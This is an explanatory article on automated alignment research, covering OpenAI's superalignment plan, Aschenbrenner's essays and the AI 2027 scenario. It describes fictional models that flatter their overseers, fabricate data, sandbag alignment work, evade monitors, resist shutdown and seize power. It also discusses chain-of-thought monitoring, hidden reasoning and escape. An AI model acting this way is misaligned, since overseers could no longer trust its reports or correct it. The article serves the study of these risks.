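# Automated alignment research in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

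## OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to work out how to make other, usually more capable, AI systems safe to run. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. If a programmer asks a coding model to make a program pass its tests, an aligned model fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team to automate alignment research in July 2023. The idea is also central to two widely read accounts of the coming years, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

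The idea responds to a weakness in how companies train their models. ChatGPT's good behaviour in 2023 came largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. For example, a rater sees two summaries of a news article and picks the better one, and many thousands of such choices teach the model what people want from a summary. This works as long as the rater can tell which output is better. If the same rater compared two proofs in advanced mathematics, the ratings would mostly reflect which one looked more convincing.

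Training on such ratings encourages reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture. Deleting the tests is a simple example. Scheming is worse, because the model deliberately hides aims that conflict with its developers', for example by behaving well whenever it suspects it is being tested. A rater who sees only the good behaviour cannot tell a scheming model from an aligned one.

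### The July 2023 announcement

In the post *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI called this problem superalignment and named the team after it. Sutskever and Leike conceded that nobody at the company knew how to steer such systems, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would not work on them because people could not reliably supervise them.

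The team proposed to approach the problem indirectly by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of compute (computing power) and use it to align stronger systems step by step. Because the plan depended on that first system, the team needed a scalable method of training it, a way to validate the result, and a stress test of the whole pipeline. Three weeks later, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike at length about the details in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

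The training method had to supply a signal on tasks that people find hard to judge. Part of that signal would come from scalable oversight, in which AI assistance helps people judge work they could not judge alone. Leike gave the example of code. People are notoriously bad at finding bugs, but they can confirm a bug once a second model's critique points it out. People with a good critic can supervise harder work, which lets them train a better critic, and the process can repeat. The approach assumes, as Leike said explicitly, that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, much as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one.

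Filan worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, and that each round would then entrench the error. Leike called the worry valid and proposed to measure the problem. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in an answer and count how often a person with AI help finds it. They also train a copy of the model to tell the original answer from the flawed one, and compare the copy's accuracy with how often the model mentions the flaw when it writes a critique. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems it does not report. Leike liked this test because it works without an answer key, which alignment research lacks.

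The rest of the training signal would come from generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervised. The team was splitting datasets into easy problems, defined as those a small model gets right, and harder ones, then looking for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. In a closely related approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns the intended behaviour from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels. For example, researchers might train a large model on a small model's partly wrong answers to chess puzzles, hoping the large model will solve puzzles the small one missed. That December, the team released experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

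Validation meant checking the trained model with methods that had played no part in its training, so that it could not simply have learned to pass them. OpenAI planned to automate the search for both bad behaviour and bad internals. Searching the internals requires interpretability, which means working out what a model is computing from its internal activity. OpenAI's researchers had found, for instance, a neuron that fired on text about Canada. Leike explained that to show more than a correlation, they would have to edit the text and check that the neuron switched off. Nobody can do this by hand for an entire model, so OpenAI had GPT-4, its best model at the time, write an explanation for every neuron in the much older GPT-2. Leike said most of the explanations were not very good. He considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but thought it might expose deception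 that behaviour alone would not reveal.

For the stress test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its techniques caught them. Leike wanted to know how hard it is for a model to lie consistently under questioning without giving itself away. He ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's computers because it might succeed. The team could instead train a model to pursue a harmless goal that requires the same deceit, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase.

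OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years, by mid-2027, and dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured to date, including hardware still on order, to the problem. Leike's timetable allowed two years to find the techniques and a third year to finish most of the automated researcher, which left about a year for the researcher to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. Leike gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually working. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the chance of meeting the narrower four-year goal at 15%.

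### What "human-level" meant

The automated researcher did not have to match a person at every skill. Language models in 2023 knew more facts than any person but were worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper, and Leike expected later models to be uneven too. He cared how useful a model was for alignment research compared with its more alarming abilities: lying coherently, persuading an engineer to leak it, or copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine. He told Filan that OpenAI could measure all of these. The plan needed a model that became good at research before it became good at escaping.

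OpenAI aimed for a roughly human-level system because Leike did not know how to align a superintelligence directly. He thought it would be much easier to align a system about as smart as its makers and then run it in enormous numbers, which he called a "minimal viable product for alignment". The system also did not have to be as capable as the technology allowed. A chatbot loses customers if safety training makes it less capable, but an in-house researcher competes only with hiring more people, so OpenAI could accept slow and closely supervised training. The automated researcher's first task would be to align its own successor. Only a later system in the chain would find a way to align superintelligence, perhaps one with mathematical guarantees, and Leike said that nobody yet knew what that method would look like.

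Leike expected AI to take over research one kind of task at a time across the whole team, rather than replace employees one by one, while people concentrated on the remaining tasks. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of tasks. The last few percent matter because, if AI's share takes almost no time, the human share limits how fast the team can go. A team that still does 10% of the work by hand can go at most ten times faster, one that does 1% a hundred times faster, and one that does 0.1% a thousand times faster.

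Much of alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as writing and running machine learning experiments. Every AI company wants to automate this work, and Leike assumed that they would. His team's job was to automate work on questions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve scalable oversight, a question specialists disagree on. He thought even this work would break down into small requests. For example, a model could suggest next steps for a finished paper and a person could judge them immediately, without the model ever having to pursue a goal over months.

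Filan doubted this because choosing the next step well seems to require keeping the whole goal in view, and a system that can plan, invent and reason expertly about misalignment already sounds dangerous. In that case, people would have to solve much of the problem before the automated researcher could start. Leike replied that researchers can write the broader goal into the model's instructions, and that the order in which models acquire useful and dangerous skills is an empirical question. That is a fair answer, but the plan still depends on that order, which he admitted was very hard to predict.

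This path eventually leads to a handoff, where people rely on AI systems' alignment work even though they can no longer check it themselves. For example, they might adopt a training method because it did well in the AI's experiments, although nobody on the staff understands why it works. Leike wanted people to stay in control even then, by keeping track at a high level of what the systems were trying to do.

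Leike also favored automation because he thought it reasonably likely that progress would become very fast once AI systems did the research that improves AI systems, often called an intelligence explosion. For example, a model might find a way to train its successor with less compute, and the successor might then find a way that uses even less. Human researchers could not keep pace, but automated ones might do thousands of years' worth of work in a week. The same automation would speed up research on making models more capable, but Leike argued that alignment had more to gain because it was the smaller field. His argument assumes that alignment researchers get enough compute to run their share of the automated workers.

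### The end of the team

The team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with it who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation. They said that executives had routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small share at first and most of it at the end. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained.

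Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike said much the same in public. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of the sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers had left by late August, including Collin Burns, who had led the work on generalisation.

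The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether automating alignment research can work. Leike's team tried GPT-4 on alignment research in 2023 and found it not smart enough to be of much use. OpenAI disbanded the team before models improved enough for a real trial.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say now

OpenAI has since returned to the idea in a broader form. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company wanted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) tied that goal to alignment, writing that to make sufficient progress on alignment, "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us". Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, the post Sutskever once held.

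OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that the company has reached its intern goal, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now aims to build the full researcher by March 2028, and says that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is a change from 2023, when Leike's team wanted a specialist that could be less capable than the technology allowed. OpenAI now intends to build a general AI researcher, which will speed up capabilities as well, and to use it for alignment too.

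The division of labour inside OpenAI so far resembles the one Leike predicted. AI agents write code, monitor training runs and fix broken infrastructure, while high-level planning is still a very small part of their output. Over the six months before the post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

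In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave the urgency of automated alignment research as one reason OpenAI does not put more effort into mathematics. He doubted that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone would soon find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. Until then OpenAI depends on testing, and the method it relies on most is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If a coding model writes that it will change a test so that its code passes, a monitor can catch the cheat before it happens. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. He thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

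Leike took the original plan to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post on his personal blog, his goal is still a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do it. By then, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading. Leike thought the automated researcher was in sight, but he conceded that a good part of a year's work on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear measure of success, had brought little progress, and that alignment research is such a task. He proposed starting with the parts of the field where researchers can measure progress.

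Anthropic's statements present automated alignment more as a line of research than as a company strategy. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether language models could help align themselves. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described AI systems that devise training to reduce faults such as deception in other models, and Anthropic said that automating this kind of training could become practical in the near term. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in AI and other fields as soon as early 2027, but none of the roadmap's public goals is to automate alignment research.

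### The two texts

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024, weeks after the superalignment team disbanded. He had worked on that team, and OpenAI's announcement credits him as a contributor; Fortune (2024) relayed reports that the company had fired him for leaking information. His essays defend automated alignment research as the default plan. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a forecast written as a story with two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. He had joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024 because, as Kahn quotes him, he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The fictional company in *AI 2027* follows the same plan, which fails in one ending and narrowly works in the other.

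## Situational Awareness: the case for automating alignment research

Aschenbrenner makes his case in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He writes as an optimist who had argued against pausing AI development and thought misaligned superintelligence was probably not the biggest risk from AI. He believed that researchers could solve the alignment problem but had not yet done so and might have very little time.

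He describes the problem as adding side constraints to a capable system. Suppose a company trains a model by trial and error to run a business, and rewards it for making money over a long period. The training reinforces whatever works, and lying, fraud and hacking sometimes work. The company therefore wants to add rules such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law". RLHF can enforce such rules only while raters can follow the model's work.

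Aschenbrenner proposes that people first align "somewhat-superhuman" systems with methods close to today's. If they can trust those systems, they would then use them to do the research needed to align vastly superhuman ones.

### Why people cannot cross the whole gap

Aschenbrenner compares people supervising a true superintelligence to first graders supervising someone with a doctorate. The first graders could not tell good work from bad. A smart high schooler would still struggle but could catch some mistakes, and he expects people to be in roughly this position during the first stage.

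The wider gap would be even harder to handle if it opened quickly, and Situational Awareness says an intelligence explosion might take AI from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Researchers usually improve safety methods by finding failures and fixing them, which takes time and requires failures that people can survive. A chatbot that says a bad word does little harm, but people might not survive a superintelligence that copies itself out of its data centre and hacks the military.

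The systems at the end of that year would also be unfamiliar. Aschenbrenner expected AI researchers to have replaced today's architectures and training methods several times over, and he thought the final models would almost certainly no longer reason in words. Alignment researchers today cannot run experiments on such models because they do not exist. Automated researchers could study each new kind of system as it appeared, working as fast as the systems designing it. Leike made the same point about speed in 2023, and it is the strongest reason for the plan.

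His first stage is more demanding than OpenAI's 2023 plan for a "roughly human-level" researcher. He expected AI abilities to be uneven, so a system that could do a human researcher's whole job would already be far better than people at parts of it. It might still be poor at planning, for example, while submitting a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented. People would therefore need something better than RLHF to trust even the first automated researchers.

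### The bets for the first stage

Aschenbrenner hoped that several partly successful methods would together be enough, since he did not expect any single one to be. Like Leike, he started from the idea that judging research is easier than producing it. He can spend months or years writing a paper that a colleague can assess in a couple of hours, though catching fraud may take longer. Teams of experts could therefore give low ratings to much of the misbehaviour by a model somewhat smarter than they are. He thought this approach had limits, since GPT-3 could not reliably catch a malicious GPT-4.

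Scalable oversight should extend what human raters can check. If a model writes a million lines of code, a rater can't realistically tell whether it contains a security backdoor. A second model trained as a critic might flag line 394,894 as suspicious, which the rater can then check. Aschenbrenner expected this to help a lot when a model's work is superhuman mainly in quantity.

He was less hopeful about work that is superhuman in kind. If a model invented quantum physics while its supervisors knew only Newtonian physics, a critic could point to the equation that matters most, but the supervisors would lack the concepts to judge it. The code example works because a person can understand each line on its own.

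For problems like the physics example, Aschenbrenner relied more on generalisation. People would train a model to be honest on questions they can check and hope it stays honest on questions they cannot. He had some grounds for this hope, because models trained with RLHF on English examples also tend to behave well in French and Spanish. He also argued that a very capable model that breaks the law should already know it is doing so, so training has to draw out a concept the model already has, and weak supervision might be enough for that.

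He admitted that he might be biased towards this approach because he had helped introduce it. In the weak-to-strong experiments he worked on at OpenAI, generalisation closed only part of the gap between a small supervisor and a larger model. The models tested also had no reason to resist their supervisors, whereas a scheming model would.

Interpretability might show whether models are as honest as hoped. Aschenbrenner considered fully reverse engineering a neural network a moonshot, comparable to reverse engineering the human brain. He preferred "top-down" methods, which look for one kind of information without explaining the rest of the model. Researchers had used one such method to find where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited the model to place the tower in Rome. Aschenbrenner was increasingly confident that similar techniques could produce an "AI lie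 detector" that finds the parts of a network that are active when the model lies.

It is hard to know what the detector has found. Several patterns inside a model may look like "truth" to a researcher. One may track what the model knows, another what a typical person would believe, and a third what raters want to hear. All three agree on easy questions but differ on hard ones, where nobody has the answers needed to tell them apart. Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that most of these techniques depend on a supervisor smarter than the model, on favourable generalisation, or on both. His bets are therefore less independent than they look, and if generalisation fails, the lie detector may fail too.

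Reading a model's chain of thought is a simpler check, provided that the text stays readable and reflects the reasoning that produces the model's answer. Aschenbrenner thought simple measurements and fixes could preserve both properties for a while, and that the field badly neglected this work. He expected the advantage to be temporary. In 2026, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on such monitoring less and less, which suggests that the advantage is already shrinking.

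The last bet is adversarial testing, in which researchers try to encounter every kind of failure in the lab before it happens outside. They can, for instance, plant a hidden bad behaviour in a model and see whether safety training removes it. Early experiments showed that such behaviour can survive. Aschenbrenner wanted the same research to produce warning lines that companies would agree on in advance, such as a rule that a model's reasoning must stay readable. He described the science of measuring alignment as still in its infancy. This is a serious gap in the plan because the second stage depends on those measurements.

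### The second stage

*Situational Awareness* describes an intelligence explosion that ends with 100 million automated AI researchers completing a decade of machine learning progress in perhaps less than a year. Some of these researchers would work on alignment, starting with systems only moderately more capable than themselves.

Aschenbrenner attached conditions to this stage. Companies should be willing to give a large share of their compute to automated alignment research, even if this slows capabilities research. They would need strong guarantees that the AI systems' research is sound, and much better measurements of misalignment than anyone had in 2024. They would also need extremely high confidence in their methods before each tenfold increase in scale. He wanted them eventually to treat approving a new generation of superintelligence as seriously as deciding to launch a military operation.

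He also wanted further layers of defence, including data centres cut off from outside networks, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, models trained without material on biology and chemistry, and limits on the riskiest training methods. He expected a true superintelligence to get past almost any security scheme, but thought these measures would give people more room for error in the meantime.

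### Aschenbrenner's doubts

Aschenbrenner himself raises the most obvious objection, that people would be asking AI systems how to align AI systems without being sure that the first ones were aligned. A dishonest AI system could report that a training method works when it does not, or leave out the experiment that would have exposed the failure. The first-stage bets are meant to rule this out, but they mostly yield evidence about work that people can at least partly check, and the second stage begins when people can no longer check the work even partly.

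He also worried that alignment research might be harder to automate than capabilities research. Researchers can measure a model's coding ability by counting how many of its programs pass their tests, but they have no equally clear measure of whether it would stay honest after becoming ten times more capable. If AI improves fastest where the measures are clear, automation could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment that it is supposed to close. An international race would add to the pressure to favour capabilities.

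People would still have to make the most important decisions, probably with ambiguous evidence. Aschenbrenner imagines a situation in which a model misbehaves in a test and its developers adjust the training until the misbehaviour stops. The automated researchers report good alignment scores, the staff do not fully understand why, and China has just stolen the model and is close behind. The developers must then decide whether to continue. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that no company had shown much willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

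Aschenbrenner gives the first stage "a pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working, but the second stage frightens him much more. In a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", and adds that it may be the only one available. The essay is a weaker endorsement of automation than its confident tone suggests, because he argues that automation is the best available route to aligned superintelligence but does not show that it is safe enough to pursue.

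### Testing the forecast

Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) as soon as 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade. AGI here means AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Automated AI research is central to his definition of AGI, so he in effect expected that as soon as 2027 too.

Kannegieter (2024), in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that these dates were far too early. He wrote that large language models could not reason and only imitated the text of people who can. He cited GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with long numbers and a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also doubted that developers would find enough good training data or stop models from making things up. An automated researcher that invented even a few results and then built on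 them would soon be useless. He noted that AI researchers in one survey, on average, did not expect a 50% chance of automating work like their own until 2060.

Kannegieter thought the date also mattered for policy. Leaders who believe a decisive contest is three years away can justify almost anything to win it, while an extra decade would leave time for safety research and building trust between countries.

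The evidence since then favours Aschenbrenner on timing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, put the share at 1% in March. It added that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research in August, and that about 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kannegieter's claim that language models cannot reason through new problems. They do not yet confirm the 2027 forecast, because Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

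The pace is also well short of a decade of progress in a year, which would be ten times the normal rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations. Aschenbrenner expected the tenfold pace only once AI had taken over the research, so a doubling before then does not refute him.

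The 26% figure is much weaker evidence about alignment research because it covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development. Claude's share of the alignment work could be higher or lower. Some of the progress should carry over, since alignment researchers also write code and run experiments. But METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks, and Leike had reported little progress on the "hard fuzzy tasks" that set alignment research apart. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress. If judging alignment evidence is one of those tasks, Claude's share of Anthropic's research and development could keep rising while alignment research speeds up only a little.

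Aschenbrenner used AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, as a model for training general intelligence. One of Kannegieter's criticisms was that every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, while most real tasks offer no such signal. That criticism still applies to alignment research, which also lacks a clear signal of success, as Aschenbrenner's own worry about unclear metrics implies.

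The figure also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not whether people can trust the results. It supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the automated labour will exist, but leaves open whether the AIs doing it will be honest. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before they carry it out, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. This is a version of the monitoring he called for, but the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through.

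His condition about compute is easier to check. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Even so, 12% does not seem like the large share that Aschenbrenner thought companies might need to commit.

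## AI 2027: the same plan failing and narrowly working

Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic about the first stage, aligning AI systems somewhat smarter than people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how that stage could go wrong. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. By spring 2027 its newest model, Agent-3, is a superhuman programmer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it at once.

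In April, OpenBrain "follows the Leike & Sutskever (2023) playbook", OpenAI's superalignment plan. The company tries to use existing methods to align Agent-3, checks whether that worked, and then uses Agent-3 to work out how to align the next model.

### Agent-3 tries to look good

The alignment training partly succeeds. OpenBrain's Spec is a document that sets out the goals and rules the company wants its models to follow. Agent-3 does not scheme against the company, but it does what looks good to the staff rather than what is good. For example, it uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes makes up data.

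Agent-3 turns out this way because OpenBrain can reliably reward honesty only where it can check the answer. In machine learning tasks with clear answers, researchers can tell honest reports from dishonest ones, and Agent-3 passes their honesty tests. Elsewhere, a report that merely seems honest is rewarded as much as an honest one. Agent-3 therefore learns to be honest about what the staff can check and to say what pleases them about everything else. If they ask about the AI race, it mentions some serious theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working well.

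The checks on Agent-3 are inconclusive. Researchers catch it lying less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. They give it the same experiment twice, wiping its memory in between, to see whether the results agree. They also stage temptations, such as telling it that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave, but Agent-3 is smart enough to guess that such tests exist. The results fit either a model that has internalized the Spec or one that will behave differently once its circumstances change. Most of the staff who know about Agent-3 believe the first explanation because they have no specific evidence for the second.

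OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to help align Agent-4. The copies of Agent-3 try, but they fail for much the same reasons as the people did. They cannot reliably tell success from failure, and the company's leaders will not give up much capability for safety. Because this failure does not depend on scheming, ruling out scheming in the first automated researchers would not be enough to prevent it.

The story also assumes that people can no longer read the models' reasoning. When a model reasons in text, each token (a word or part of a word) gives it about 17 bits of information to use in later steps. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 also reuse the long lists of numbers it computes internally, which might hold more than a thousand times as much information. This makes Agent-3 more capable, but nobody can read the lists. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if the first AI systems to automate AI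 research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story would be considerably more optimistic.

### Agent-4 schemes

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain has trained it mostly to succeed at long, difficult tasks, and only a little to be honest. It ends up caring about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

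Agent-4 still does most of its work well, since the staff would notice and retrain a model that stopped being useful. It holds back only on the small share of alignment research that it expects would either solve the problem or expose its scheming. A manager who counted finished projects would consider it a productive alignment researcher. Agent-4 also plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

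OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. The model's results on some alignment tasks look suspiciously weak, and tools that search its internal activity for signs of deception keep raising alarms, though they also raise false ones. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming, but they do not show that Agent-4 is scheming.

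The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the decision passes to a committee of company leaders and government officials. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### The cost of checking

The committee hesitates because checking takes time and OpenBrain is moving very fast. AI 2027 measures this speed with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that a company makes in one week with AI help. Algorithmic progress means better ways of training and running models, as opposed to using more compute. With Agent-4 the multiplier is about 50, so OpenBrain would lose about a year of ordinary progress for each week it spent checking instead of advancing.

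OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain stopped for two months, it would give up about eight years of progress at the old pace and probably its whole lead. Two months also might not be long enough to check the work. People already needed several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. If each day's work took three days to check, two months of Agent-3's research would take six months, and Agent-4 is faster and harder to follow.

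The eight-year figure somewhat overstates the damage. At that speed OpenBrain would soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design, so a pause would only delay many of the gains, though the lead over DeepCent would be harder to regain.

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue with Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. The AI systems gradually take control, then wipe out humanity with a biological weapon in 2030.

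### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4, it turns out, had mostly learned how to interpret neural networks and was hiding the results so that it could use them on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts it down and adopts a new strategy:

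1. Train Safer-1, a misaligned model that reasons in English, so that people can read what it is planning.
2. Try different kinds of training on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which goals from the Spec took hold.
3. Train Safer-2, which has a similar design but is aligned as well as readable.
4. Build Safer-3, a much smarter model whose reasoning people cannot read but Safer-2 can.
5. Repeat the fourth step, with each model overseeing a more capable one.

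Safer-1 is safe enough to use because it has trouble plotting in secret. OpenBrain avoids training Safer-1's written reasoning to look nice, since that could teach it to hide bad intentions. Other software rewords the reasoning, which would scramble any code hidden in the word choice. On large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

Because the models' reasoning is readable, the researchers can now see whether a change in training worked. They train many misaligned models, read their reasoning to find out what went wrong, and try again until they reach Safer-2. AI systems do all the coding and most of the intellectual work, while people read the reports and argue about them. Automated alignment research works here much as Leike had hoped, but only because people can check the most important step.

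Readability slows research. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, while Agent-4 had reached 70. Safer-2, which appears in January 2028, roughly matches the Agent-4 of the previous October, so OpenBrain has lost about three months. By then DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain stays competitive because the President has effectively shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and had them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The ending therefore depends on an extraordinary government intervention as well as a successful research strategy.

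In April 2028 Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than the best people in every field. OpenBrain has a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe to use, and tests suggest that current methods would catch a scheming model. But AI systems wrote most of the safety case and the tests. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though nobody at the company could have been sure when they relied on it.

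### How believable is the good ending?

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and is not a plan they think anyone should aim for, although they prefer its decision to slow down. They added that many people, most notably at OpenAI and Anthropic, seemed to be aiming for something like that ending.

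Max Harms thought the ending was even less realistic than the AI Futures Project did, writing in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expected Agent-4 to foresee the shutdown, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and to escape from its data centres as a precaution. He also expected that a country that rolled back its best model would be overtaken, and that leaders would ask for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. The AI Futures Project later partly agreed with him about Agent-4, saying in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* that it was plausible Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight".

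Harms's objection to the training method matters more for automated alignment research. OpenBrain does not directly train Safer-1's reasoning to look good, but its researchers discard models whose reasoning looks bad and keep those that seem safe. Harms pointed out that this selection creates a similar pressure. After enough rounds, the surviving model may be aligned, or it may be misaligned in a way its reasoning no longer reveals. AI 2027 assumes the model is aligned without showing why the alternative is unlikely.

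A LessWrong post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, argues that models that reason in readable text may never become capable enough to automate AI research. The argument extrapolates from models released up to autumn 2025, when progress on long tasks seemed to be slowing. METR has found that progress at Anthropic has since sped up, which weakens the argument. The post may still be right that the most capable models will not reason in readable text, which would fit what Pachocki reported about newer models.

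### What the AI Futures Project recommends

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its recommendation as another detailed scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

The agreement would forbid a rapid intelligence explosion and require developers to publish their frontier research, including their alignment methods. Both countries would track AI chips so that neither could secretly break the deal. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that chip makers would sell only to licensed customers and that inspectors from both sides would check that they did. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to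 hide.

Plan A keeps automated alignment research, and the group still expects a handoff, but people would have far longer to check the research. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the aim is roughly a decade of slower, transparent development (episode summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Many researchers would have years to work with roughly human-level AI systems, whereas OpenBrain had about five months between trying to align Agent-3 and running Agent-4.

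An alignment roadmap accompanying *AI 2040* describes how a company might carry out the handoff. It assumes that a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and has no international deal to rely on, which is a worse situation than Plan A. According to a *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the company should improve its models until they are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. It should then pause and use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy and good at safety work.

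The company then hands over to AI systems, which do almost all the work of aligning their successors and also make the strategic decisions. The company keeps part of its lead in reserve so that these systems also have time to proceed carefully. Smarter models would probably not help much before the handover, because people would have to hold back the models' research until they understood it well enough to check it.

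The roadmap is a very rough draft, and it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome. It also predicts that real companies will do worse. They will probably never decide to hand over to the AI systems, but just keep scaling up until people are too slow to follow what the systems are doing. So even with a responsible company in charge, a lead of a few months looks far too short for this strategy.

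### Testing the forecast

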